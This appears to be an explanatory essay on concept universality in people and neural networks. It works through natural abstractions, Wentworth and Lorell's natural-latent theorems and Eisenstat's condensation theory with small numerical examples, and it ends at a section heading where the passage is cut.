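# Theory-first and experiment-first routes to establishing concept universality

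## What concept universality claims, and two ways of establishing it

Concept universality is the claim that different learners in the same environment come to use the same concepts. The learners may be people, animals or neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are adjusted by training on examples. For example, people who deal with a turning gear track how fast it turns, and almost none of them care about the jittering of its vast number of atoms. Suppose engineers trained two neural networks separately on film of machinery, without labelling any speeds, and each network developed an internal quantity that rose and fell with the gear's speed. Both would have the concept of speed, at least in a loose sense.

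The loose sense leaves out how each network represents the concept. One network might hold the speed in a single unit, as revolutions per minute, while the other spreads its logarithm over hundreds of units. Each number can be computed from the other, so the two networks carry the same information, but a researcher who compared them unit by unit would find no match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. By this definition, a network's concept need not have a human name, so networks could share concepts that people lack.

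*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of a research programme that John Wentworth started, gives an intuitive argument for expecting different learners to share concepts. A learner is far smaller than the world, so it has to throw most information away, and the information worth keeping is whatever affects things some distance off. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because noise washes out those small effects before they reach the mouse. The same applies to learners with quite different aims, so they should keep similar summaries, though the argument does not settle how similar.

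### Four claims of different strength

Chan, Lang and Jenner use the word "abstraction" for a summary that drops unimportant detail, and "natural abstraction" for one that many systems learn. They split universality into four claims:

1. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions.
2. The set of abstractions that most systems use is roughly discrete.
3. Most general-purpose systems can learn all of them.
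4. Humans and machine-learning models both use them.

The subset claim says that systems draw their concepts from the same small pool of information. One system may track a gear's speed and another its mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. This claim could be true even if no two systems shared a single concept. One system might track the gear's speed ω, and another a blend of speed and temperature T, ω^α·T^β, for some pair of exponents. Varying the exponents continuously gives infinitely many blends, each keeping slightly different information, and all of them draw on the same pool. Evidence that systems draw on one pool is therefore not evidence that they divide it up in the same way. Discreteness is the additional claim that systems track ω and T themselves rather than blends of the two. Chan and colleagues allow for some blurring at the edges,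 but too little for neighbouring abstractions to merge.

Even if an AI system's concepts are discrete, humans might share none of them. The claim about general-purpose systems addresses this worry. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but can learn it from a few examples. If every general learner can do the same for every natural abstraction, a future AI system's concepts should not be fundamentally alien to people, though a larger system may track more detail than a human brain can hold.

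Whether humans and current machine-learning models belong to the class of systems the claim covers is another separate question, since "most cognitive systems" could share their concepts even if today's image classifiers fell outside the class. The boundary of the class is vague, though Wentworth's working guess in 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include brains and, plausibly, networks that learn by many small adjustments. Finding human concepts in a language model would not establish universality either. The model learns by predicting human writing, which rewards human concepts, so their presence does not show whether a learner without that writing would have formed them.

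A missing concept is also hard to interpret. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, describes two systems with the same goals and equipment, except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first has a concept of blue, few people would count that against universality, because the second could not observe colour. That seems right, but no two learners have quite the same inputs, goals and size, and if every such difference can excuse a missing concept, no finding could refute the hypothesis. To make it testable, its proponents have to state in advance which differences should leave the concepts unchanged.

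Barez and colleagues make a different distinction, between weak and strong universality. In the weak version, models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently. In the strong version, the internal representations themselves approach one canonical form. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects that strong universality assumes all capable systems share a goal and approach a single best solution, and seems to reduce every remaining difference between them to noise. The subset claim is more modest on this point because it allows learners with different needs to keep different parts of the pool.

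### The vocabulary of information and of networks

Much of the theory concerns latent variables, or latents, which are quantities that a learner never observes but uses to explain what it does observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) illustrates the idea with many rolls of a die of unknown bias, but the arithmetic is easier with coins. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin blindly and flips it twice. The flips are the observed variables, and the identity of the coin is the latent.

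The entropy of a variable X is the average number of bits needed to state its value, where one bit answers one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values of X. Before any flip, the identity of the coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the average number of bits still needed to state A once B is known. After one flip, the odds on the coin's identity are 90 to 10, so stating it takes about 0.47 more bits. When B determines A, H(A|B) is zero. H(A|B) and H(B|A) can differ. For example, the number on an ordinary die determines whether it is even or odd, so H(parity|number) = 0, but knowing the parity leaves three equally likely numbers, so H(number|parity) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Similarly, one system's concept can be a function of another's without the reverse being true.

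Mutual information is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B). The first flip gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the coin. Mutual information, unlike conditional entropy, is symmetric, so the coin also gives 0.53 bits about the flip.

When the coin is unknown, the two flips are related. Both land heads 41% of the time, compared with 25% for two unrelated fair flips. Knowing the coin removes this relation. With the first coin, for example, the second flip has a 90% chance of landing heads whatever the first flip showed. The flips are conditionally independent given the coin, which means that the latent (the coin) accounts for everything the observed variables (the flips) have in common.

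A model with no bag and no hidden coin can also account for these results. In this model, the first flip is fair and the second repeats it 82% of the time, which again gives two heads 41% of the time, two tails 41%, and each mixed result 9%. The two models make the same predictions about the pair of flips but share no internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell connect this problem with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that models can make the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. This is the basic obstacle to establishing concept universality, because showing that two systems behave alike does not show that they use the same concepts.

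Information measures have a limitation too, because they ignore how hard it is to extract the information. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled message has the highest possible mutual information with the original, but is useless to anyone who wants to read it. Two systems could therefore share a concept in the information-theoretic sense even if nobody could translate between them in practice.

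A direction in a network is a weighted combination of units, and an activation is the value that a unit or direction takes on a given input. For example, if two units have activations of 3 and 4, a direction that weights them by 0.6 and 0.8 has an activation of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A feature is a unit or direction whose activation responds to some property of the input. In the simplest case, one unit has a large activation at the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature's activation changes the network's behaviour in a way that matches the property.

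Superposition is the packing of more features into a network than it has units. Two units give a plane with room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can place three features in that plane at 120° to one another. When the first feature is present at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the other two is −0.5. If the network ignores negative readings, the three can be told apart as long as they rarely occur together. Each unit now takes part in several features, which makes single units hard to interpret. Two networks could also hold the same three features at different angles and look unrelated when compared unit by unit. Much recent work therefore looks for directions instead, often with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. As Barez and colleagues stress, it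 remains a hypothesis that superposition explains why units in large language models respond to several features, since such units can arise for other reasons.

### Theorems and catalogues

Researchers who take the theory-first route start from definitions and try to prove when concepts must be shared. Wentworth and Lorell, for instance, consider two agents who make the same predictions about a set of observations. They ask what one agent's latent must be like to be a function of the other agent's latent, whatever that other latent is. Their answer is a kind of latent they call natural. Such a proof is attractive because it covers every system that meets its premises, including systems nobody has built yet.

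Researchers still have to show that real systems meet those premises. Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, so a usable theorem has to tolerate some error, and researchers have to measure how large that error is in practice. Proving that concepts of a certain kind are shareable also doesn't prove that learners form them. Wentworth has hoped for what he calls selection theorems, proofs that a system under a given selection pressure, such as natural selection or a training procedure, will develop a given property. When Chan and colleagues reviewed the programme in 2023, no selection theorem implied any form of universality, and no result addressed discreteness. They also quote Wentworth calling the whole hypothesis "mainly an empirical claim".

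The experiment-first route starts from trained networks. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) states its version of universality as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. A researcher picks some networks, extracts features from each, chooses a rule for when two features match, and counts the matches. The result describes real systems and doesn't require proof that an idealised condition holds.

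Experimental evidence covers only the systems examined, and only what the chosen method can detect in them. Counting the features that recur across ten image classifiers does not limit what an eleventh might contain if it has a different design or was trained on different images. Networks in one study also tend to share training data and architecture, so a match may reflect those shared choices more than the structure of the world. A failed match is just as ambiguous, because the concept may be absent or the method may have missed it.

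Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the theory of deep learning to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, to biology. They expect the two to support each other. They also count behaviours that recur across many systems as one sign that a theory is possible, because recurrence shows which phenomena need a general explanation. The theory they have in mind aims to predict average behaviour accurately more than to provide worst-case guarantees, so the theory-first route sometimes ends in a number or a shape that experimenters can look for, rather than a guarantee.

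### What hangs on the answer

People who want to interpret an AI system's concepts need to know how far their findings apply to other systems. Barez and colleagues argue that under strong universality, detailed findings about one model, and the methods that produced them, should transfer more readily to other models. If only weak universality holds, such findings may depend on the model family and the task, and even a complete understanding of one model might not apply to another.

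Universality matters more to anyone who wants to direct a system through its concepts. In the best case that Chan and colleagues consider, human values are themselves natural abstractions that most AI systems learn by default. Alignment, which means getting a system to try to do what people want, would then only require pointing the system at something it already represents. If values are not natural abstractions but many other human concepts are, researchers would at least find those concepts in simple form inside the system. If systems do not share human concepts by default, researchers may have to put more effort into making them use such concepts.

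The claim about discreteness matters in practice because people usually convey a concept by giving examples. Suppose an operator teaches a system to shut a machine down when its gear turns too fast, and every fast gear in the examples is also hot. If the system tracks speed and temperature separately, it has two candidate concepts, and one more example could be enough to decide between them. But if it can use any blend of the two, infinitely many candidates fit the examples, and some of them will fail on the first gear that is fast and cold.

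## Natural latents: when one agent's concept must be a function of another's

The two models of the flips from the bag, one with a hidden coin and one without, predict the same results but share no internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which this cannot happen. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two regions of space or of one region at two times. The models may contain quite different latents, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob.

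Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, subject to two restrictions. Alice and Bob must assign the same probability to each combination of values of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. Each agent's latent must also account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common.

### Mediation and redundancy

The last of these requirements, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ must be independent given the latent Λ. In symbols, I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0, where the left side is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits X₁ gives about X₂ to someone who already knows Λ. The independence only has to hold within the agent's own model.

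Redundancy requires that each observed variable alone determines the latent, so H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photographed bicycle, whose colour one can read off any small patch of its frame. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

A machine that prints tickets in pairs gives an example where both conditions hold exactly. The two tickets in a pair have the same colour, red or blue with equal probability, and each has its own random serial number. X₁ is the whole first ticket and X₂ is the whole second ticket. The colour is a natural latent because either ticket shows it and, once the colour is known, the first ticket gives no further information about the second. The colour together with the first serial number also mediates, but it isn't redundant because the second ticket doesn't show that number. A constant, such as the number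 7, is trivially redundant but doesn't mediate.

In the approximate versions, a latent has mediation error ε_med if I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε_med, and redundancy error ε_red if both H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are at most ε_red. The identity of the coin drawn from the bag mediates exactly between two single flips, but it is a poor approximation to a natural latent because its redundancy error is 0.47 bits out of 1. If X₁ and X₂ are batches of nine flips each, the redundancy error falls to about 0.005 bits, and the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent.

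### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem concerns two latents. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

To see why, suppose that Bob's latent mediates between the tickets but leaves him unsure of their colour. He would learn the colour by looking at the first ticket, and so learn something new about the second. The tickets would then still be related given his latent, which contradicts mediation. So his latent must determine the colour.

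The same argument works in symbols. Λ′ is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so any uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ is information that X₁ and X₂ still share:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams of which variables depend on which, but a short calculation gives the same bound. One can split the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X₁ removes and a part that X₁ leaves:

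H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁).

If X₂ determined Λ′ exactly, X₁ could tell us no more about Λ′ than it tells us about X₂. When X₂ leaves some uncertainty about Λ′, that uncertainty has to go into the bound as well:

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂).

Substituting the second line into the first gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Small violations of the conditions therefore cause only limited error. The theorem also holds for more than two observed variables, but the paper's error bound grows with their number. For a thousand rolls of a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one variable and the last 500 as the other.

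### The theorem applied to 2,000 coin flips

The paper includes one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and before flipping it she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to recording whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, and the mediator Λ is the bias. Given the bias, all the flips are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The approximately redundant quantity Λ′ is the median of the first batch, so the first batch determines it exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

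A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 0.06. The median has roughly 1 bit of entropy in that range and almost none elsewhere, so the average should be near 0.06 bits.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red ≈ 0.058, the theorem implies that someone who knew the bias would need at most about 0.12 more bits, on average, to state the median. The factor of 2 makes this bound looser than necessary, because only one of the two batches contributes any error. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and the true value is about 0.04.

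The median is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the batches. Someone who knows only that the first batch had more heads than tails would still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact count in the first. So although the bias nearly determines the median, a wide range of biases remains possible once the median is known.

### What Alice can guarantee

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so by the theorem it determines Alice's. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, and because Bob assigns the observables the same probabilities as Alice does, the two functions agree in his model as well.

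In the ticket example, Alice might use the colour as her latent, while Bob uses the colour and the first serial number. Anyone who knows Bob's latent knows Alice's, but not the other way round. If Bob's latent were natural too, each would determine the other, and the two would differ only in how they label the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can have the guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob can use X₁ as his latent. X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could have, it must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two facts together are the redundancy condition.

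The converse requires Alice's own latent to mediate. Otherwise, she could get her guarantee by choosing a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use but explains nothing.

The natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to be understood could look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist, and use words for those latents. They also suggest that a scientist could check whether a concept is a natural latent over quantities that the current theory already predicts correctly. If it is, any later theory that predicts the same quantities and explains how they interact must contain enough information to recover the concept, as general relativity has to reduce to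 Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit.

### When a natural latent exists

Two variables X₁ and X₂ often have no exact natural latent. An exact natural latent must be a function f₁ of X₁ and also a function f₂ of X₂, so f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. This is a deterministic constraint between the two variables, such as the rule that paired tickets match in colour. X₁ and X₂ must also be independent given the value that the two functions share, a condition called mediation. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if there is a constraint that meets this condition.

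The condition is hard to meet exactly. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ has some chance of occurring, the two functions can agree everywhere only if they are constant, and a constant mediates only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. Two single flips of a coin from the bag can come up in all four combinations and are not independent, so they have no exact natural latent. With nine flips in each batch, one batch can come up mostly heads and the other mostly tails, but this is very rare, and there is an approximate natural latent.

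The standard physical example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Even a small chunk of the gas contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, and every chunk gives nearly the same estimate, so the temperature satisfies approximate redundancy. It also satisfies approximate mediation, because collisions scramble the details of the molecular motion, so chunks that are not too close together are almost independent given the temperature. The same reasoning works for a single system at two times. If the system conserves one quantity over some period and thoroughly scrambles everything else, the conserved quantity is approximately a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one.

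Continuous quantities such as temperature don't fit the definition neatly. A finite chunk of gas determines the temperature only to limited precision, so one has to round it before the remaining entropy can be small. Rounding discards some of the information the chunks share, which adds to the mediation error. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work often used a looser "stochastic" definition that avoids the rounding. It requires only that, once one variable is known, the other adds little information about the latent. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error.

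In August 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). One step was invalid, and they could not repair it. A year later Lorell, working with language models, produced a new proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. It shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one, and later contributors reduced the multiplier to 96. Even 96 is too large for much practical use. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits would guarantee only a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.96 bits, which could be nearly all the information in a yes-or-no concept. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true multiplier is about 2.

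Natural latents are also poorly suited to concepts that apply to only some of the observed variables. If the machine printed three tickets and only two had to match in colour, no single latent could both account for the match and be readable from the third ticket. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows several latents of different scope.

### Agents whose predictions differ slightly

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which trained networks never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample to the hoped-for version, in which similar predictions imply similar natural latents.

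Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each strings of a million bits. Under one distribution, X₁ is random and X₂ is an exact copy of it, so the whole string is a natural latent. Under another, the two strings are random and independent, so the natural latent is empty. Alice gives almost all her weight to the first distribution and 2⁻⁵⁰ to the second, while Bob does the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two sets of predictions differ, as the average number of extra bits needed to record what happens when using the wrong set. Between Alice and Bob it is only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent is about a million bits long and Bob's is empty.

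Alice, however, is nearly certain that the strings match, and Bob is nearly certain that they don't, so a single look at the data would greatly surprise one of them. The example is therefore only weak evidence that two networks with almost equal accuracy could have unrelated concepts. But it does rule out a general theorem that the latents must be similar whenever the divergence is small relative to the amount of data. Anyone who applies the result to trained networks needs another way to handle the differences between them.

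### From translation to shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell have proved a result about translation between agents who already have latents that meet the premises. Nothing in it describes training.

Bob could use X₁ as his latent. In the gas example, he would then keep a record of every molecule in one chunk of the gas and no separate record of temperature. The theorem applies to him, since the temperature is a function of his record, but few people would say that he uses the concept of temperature. The theorem also doesn't limit how hard it is to compute Alice's latent from Bob's. So even if Alice's concept is natural and Bob meets every premise, he may have no feature for her concept, or none that anyone could find by looking inside him.

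Wentworth and Lorell offer intuitive arguments rather than a proof for the further claim that different minds will converge on natural latents. A system that predicts some observations from others, and can carry only limited information between them, should tend towards the smallest mediator. A system that must reason reliably when individual inputs fail should tend to track information that many inputs carry, and the natural latent contains all of that information. They conclude that a variety of optimised systems will often use natural latents where they exist.

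The argument from limited room is plausible, and it would exclude the Bob who remembers every molecule, but it only works if the limit is tight enough to make extra detail a disadvantage. A system might also need less than the natural latent contains. A safety valve that opens above a certain temperature needs one bit about the gas, and a tight limit would favour keeping that bit rather than the full temperature. Its concept would be a function of the natural latent, which fits the claim that systems draw on the same information but not the stronger claim that they end up with the same concepts. Selection theorems or experiments on trained networks could show whether training favours natural latents, but so far there are few of either.

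### The choice of variables

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already raised this as a problem for the whole programme in their 2023 review, because how one divides a system can determine whether it contains any redundant information.

Their example is a pair of particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Suppose both are near +1 or both near −1, and each position has an independent, normally distributed error with the same small variance. The side is then very nearly a natural latent, because either position reveals it and the errors are independent given the side. But a physicist could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the displacement from one particle to the other. These two numbers contain the same information as the two positions, yet they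 are independent, so their natural latent is empty. Adding a second copy of a variable can also change the natural latent, because it makes everything in that variable redundant.

Wentworth's earlier definition of redundant information, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, also depends on how the system is divided into variables. Information about the variables' starting values is redundant if it survives when one repeatedly picks a variable at random and redraws its value given all the others. For a gear divided into small patches, information about the speed survives because the other patches always reveal it, while information about the jitter of individual atoms soon disappears.

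Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. Influences travel locally, so it makes no sense to use variables that blend the states of five distant patches of spacetime, and an evolving creature's senses would not normally deliver such blends. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but the choice doesn't matter here, because replacing X₁ with any reversible recoding of it leaves all the entropies in the two conditions unchanged.

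The reviewers' side replied that physicists routinely describe a large collection of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. This description is reasonable but not local, because the centre of mass depends on every particle. It is also unclear whether a ban on non-local descriptions could be made precise, because many small local changes of variable, applied in sequence to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a change that involves the entire system.

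Locality seems a good reason to expect that creatures with eyes and skin will start from similar variables. It gives less guidance on where one patch should end and the next begin, and the gas example depends on those boundaries. A single molecule's speed is compatible with a wide range of temperatures, so temperature is close to a natural latent over large chunks of gas but not over individual molecules. Locality also doesn't prevent a learner from changing variables after receiving sensory data. If Bob models the two particles through their centre of mass and separation, he needs no latent to explain how those two quantities are related, and the theorem doesn't guarantee Alice that he keeps track of which side the particles are on.

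## Condensation: agreement about concepts of different scope

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) labels each latent with the observations it is about, so that a concept can apply to only some of them. For example, if only the first two of three tickets match in colour, the shared colour is labelled with tickets 1 and 2, and everything else on a ticket with that ticket alone.

Abram Demski's 2025 essay *Condensation* explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Guests bring one or more questions from a known list, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A clerk hears all of a guest's questions, then fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, the equations should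 have their own notebook with the tags for both subjects. Otherwise, when a guest asks about both, the clerk has to fetch the same equations twice. Ordinary compression instead aims to make the whole library as short as possible, and a reader typically has to decompress all of it to look up anything.

### Scopes and scores

The theory starts from observed variables X₁, …, Xₙ. Eisenstat calls them "given" variables because they can be any quantities the agents already have in common, not just raw observations. The scope of a latent is the set of observed variables it is about, and Λ_S is the latent with scope S. There is only one latent per scope, so two pieces of information about exactly the same variables count as a single latent. Many latents will be empty.

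An agent can assign information to scopes in any way, as long as the latents whose scopes include an observation together determine that observation. A question is a set Q of observations whose values someone wants to know. To answer it, the agent reads every latent whose scope overlaps Q.

The simple score adds up the entropies of all the latents read. Eisenstat mostly works with a more forgiving measure, the conditioned score:

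C(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents with scopes strictly containing S), summed over every scope S that overlaps Q.

The conditioning reflects that anyone who reads a latent also reads the wider latents above it, because a wider scope overlaps Q whenever a narrower scope inside it does. The narrower latent can therefore be written in a shorthand that only makes sense alongside the wider ones, just as a notebook on fluid mechanics can use material from the one on differential equations without explaining it again.

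C(Q) is at least H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the observations X_Q. This is because the latents read to answer Q determine the answer, so they must contain at least as much information as it does. A filing is a perfect condensation if C(Q) = H(X_Q) for every possible question Q.

### Three words and a topic

A small example shows what the score rewards. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three tokens (the units of text a language model reads) is then one of two equally likely words from that topic, cat or dog for animals and hammer or saw for tools. The three tokens contain 4 bits of information, one shared bit for the topic and one private bit for each token.

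Alice could file this information in several ways. The table gives the cost in bits of answering different questions:

| Filing | Token 1 | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (entropy of the answer) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each token whole, under itself | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one latent over all three | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic over all three, private bits separate | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
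| Topic over tokens 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

If Alice stores each token whole, she reads 2 + 2 = 4 bits to answer a question about tokens 1 and 2. That is one bit more than the answer's entropy, because she reads the topic twice. A single latent over all three tokens is as short as possible, like a compressed file, but she has to read all 4 bits to find out one token. If she stores the topic in a latent over all three tokens and each private bit under its own token, she reads 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits for the same two-token question. For every other question, the number of bits she reads also equals the entropy of the answer.

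In the last row, Alice has the right topic bit but assigns it the wrong scope. Token 1 must still be recoverable from the latents over it, so she has to store the whole word there, including a second copy of the topic. She then uses an extra bit whenever a question covers token 1 and at least one other token. Eisenstat therefore treats scope as part of the concept.

### When a perfect condensation exists

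Any excess over the minimum comes from two sources. If Λ_Q stands for all the latents read for question Q, taken together, then

C(Q) − H(X_Q) = [C(Q) − H(Λ_Q)] + H(Λ_Q|X_Q).

The term in brackets measures repetition, such as the second copy of the topic. The last term measures detail in the latents that the answer doesn't contain. Neither can be negative, so a perfect condensation has to avoid both, which gives two conditions:

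1. Each observation, on its own, determines every latent whose scope includes it.
2. Given the latents with wider scopes that contain its own, a latent is independent of all others except those with narrower scopes inside its own.

These conditions are closely related to redundancy and mediation, and just as hard to meet exactly. The coin drawn from the bag fails the first condition. If Alice files the coin's identity under both flips, answering a question about one flip takes 1 + 0.47 = 1.47 bits, although the flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A question about both flips takes 1 + 0.47 + 0.47 = 1.94 bits, although their joint entropy is 1.68 bits. If she stores each flip by itself instead, a question about one flip takes 1 bit, but a question about both takes 2 bits. Which filing is better depends on how often each question comes up, whereas in a perfect condensation the same filing is best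 for every question. With batches of nine flips instead of single flips, the coin's identity comes within about 0.005 bits of that ideal.

*Condensation* points out that some data have no good condensation. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The three bits clearly have something in common, but any two of them are independent, so no part of what they share is visible in any one. In a perfect condensation, a latent over two of the bits would have to be a function of each, and since the two are independent, it could only be a constant. Each bit is therefore left under its own scope, and answering a question about all three takes 3 bits, although the answer has an entropy of 2.

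### Why two perfect filings must agree

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations and each have a perfect condensation of them. Then, by Eisenstat's agreement theorem, for every scope, Alice's latents at that scope and at all wider scopes containing it together determine Bob's latents at those same scopes, and vice versa.

The exact case follows from Wentworth and Lorell's result that a mediator determines anything redundant. X₁ and X₂ each determine all of Bob's latents whose scopes include both observations 1 and 2. Alice's latents over observation 1 determine X₁, so they also determine these latents of Bob's, and the same holds for her latents over observation 2. Her two collections share the latents whose scopes include both observations, and the collections are independent given these shared latents. The shared latents therefore mediate between two collections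 that each determine Bob's latents, so they determine Bob's latents too. Repeating the step with each further observation extends the result to wider scopes.

The theorem covers groups of latents because single latents need not match. In the word example, Alice's private bit for token 1 might be 1 for cat and hammer and 0 for dog and saw, while Bob's is 1 for cat and saw and 0 for dog and hammer. Both filings are perfect, but Alice's bit gives no information about Bob's. If hers is 1, the word is cat or hammer with equal probability, so his is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Only someone who also knows the topic can translate between the two bits. In each filing, the group of latents at and above the scope of token 1 consists of the topic and the private bit, which together carry the same information as the word. The topic has nothing above it, so Alice's and Bob's latents for the topic must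 determine each other directly.

This partly addresses discreteness, which no result addressed when Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the field in 2023. Agents with perfect condensations can't divide information between scopes arbitrarily. However, the theory doesn't favour any way of dividing the information within a scope. If every patch of a gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature, the two have the same scope and form one latent. Alice could describe that latent by speed and temperature, and Bob by two different blends of them, and they would still fully agree by the theorem's standard.

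According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and is more interested in what agents can have in common even if there is no single correct way to represent the world. But his theorem is still a strong claim of objectivity wherever a perfect condensation exists.

### What weakens when the scores are imperfect

For a scope of two observations, the uncertainty that remains about Bob's group once Alice's group is known is at most the sum of three excesses: Bob's on a question about observation 1, Bob's on a question about observation 2, and Alice's on a question about both. If each excess is 0.01 bits, at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty remain.

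Each further observation in the scope adds two more error terms, so this argument sums 1,999 of them for a scope of 1,000 observations. Eisenstat's general theorem allows observations to be handled in batches, which can reduce the error. Splitting the 1,000 observations into two halves, for example, requires only a single step. But Alice's two collections then share every latent whose scope includes observations from both halves, even if it includes only a few from each. Bob's information must be somewhere in this larger group, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is at or above the matching scope, so the correspondence is less precise.

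### Natural latents as a special case

Any natural latent gives a condensation. If Λ is a natural latent over X₁, …, Xₙ, Alice can file it under the scope of all n observations and file each observation whole under itself. The excess on a question Q is then

[Σ H(X_i|Λ) − H(X_Q|Λ)] + H(Λ|X_Q), where the sum runs over the observations in Q.

The bracketed term is the relation that remains among the observations once Λ is known, which is at most the mediation error. The last term is at most the redundancy error. If both errors are below ε, the excess is below 2ε, so the condensation has at most double the error.

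The agreement between two natural latents also follows from the agreement theorem. Alice and Bob each assign their natural latent to the scope of all the observations. No scope is wider, so each person's group of latents at or above it contains only that natural latent. By the theorem, the two latents determine each other.

In the other direction, a good condensation yields something weaker than a natural latent. For any set of observations, the latents whose scopes include at least two of them together approximately mediate between the observations. However, recovering these latents may take all but one of the observations, whereas redundancy requires that any single observation be enough. With the three tickets, for instance, the result is the colour that tickets 1 and 2 share. Any two tickets are enough to recover it, but ticket 3 alone is not. The result is a full natural latent when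 the observations have almost no structure that only some of them share. Condensation therefore covers more cases than natural latents do, but guarantees less about each latent.

### Retrieval cost as a model of thinking

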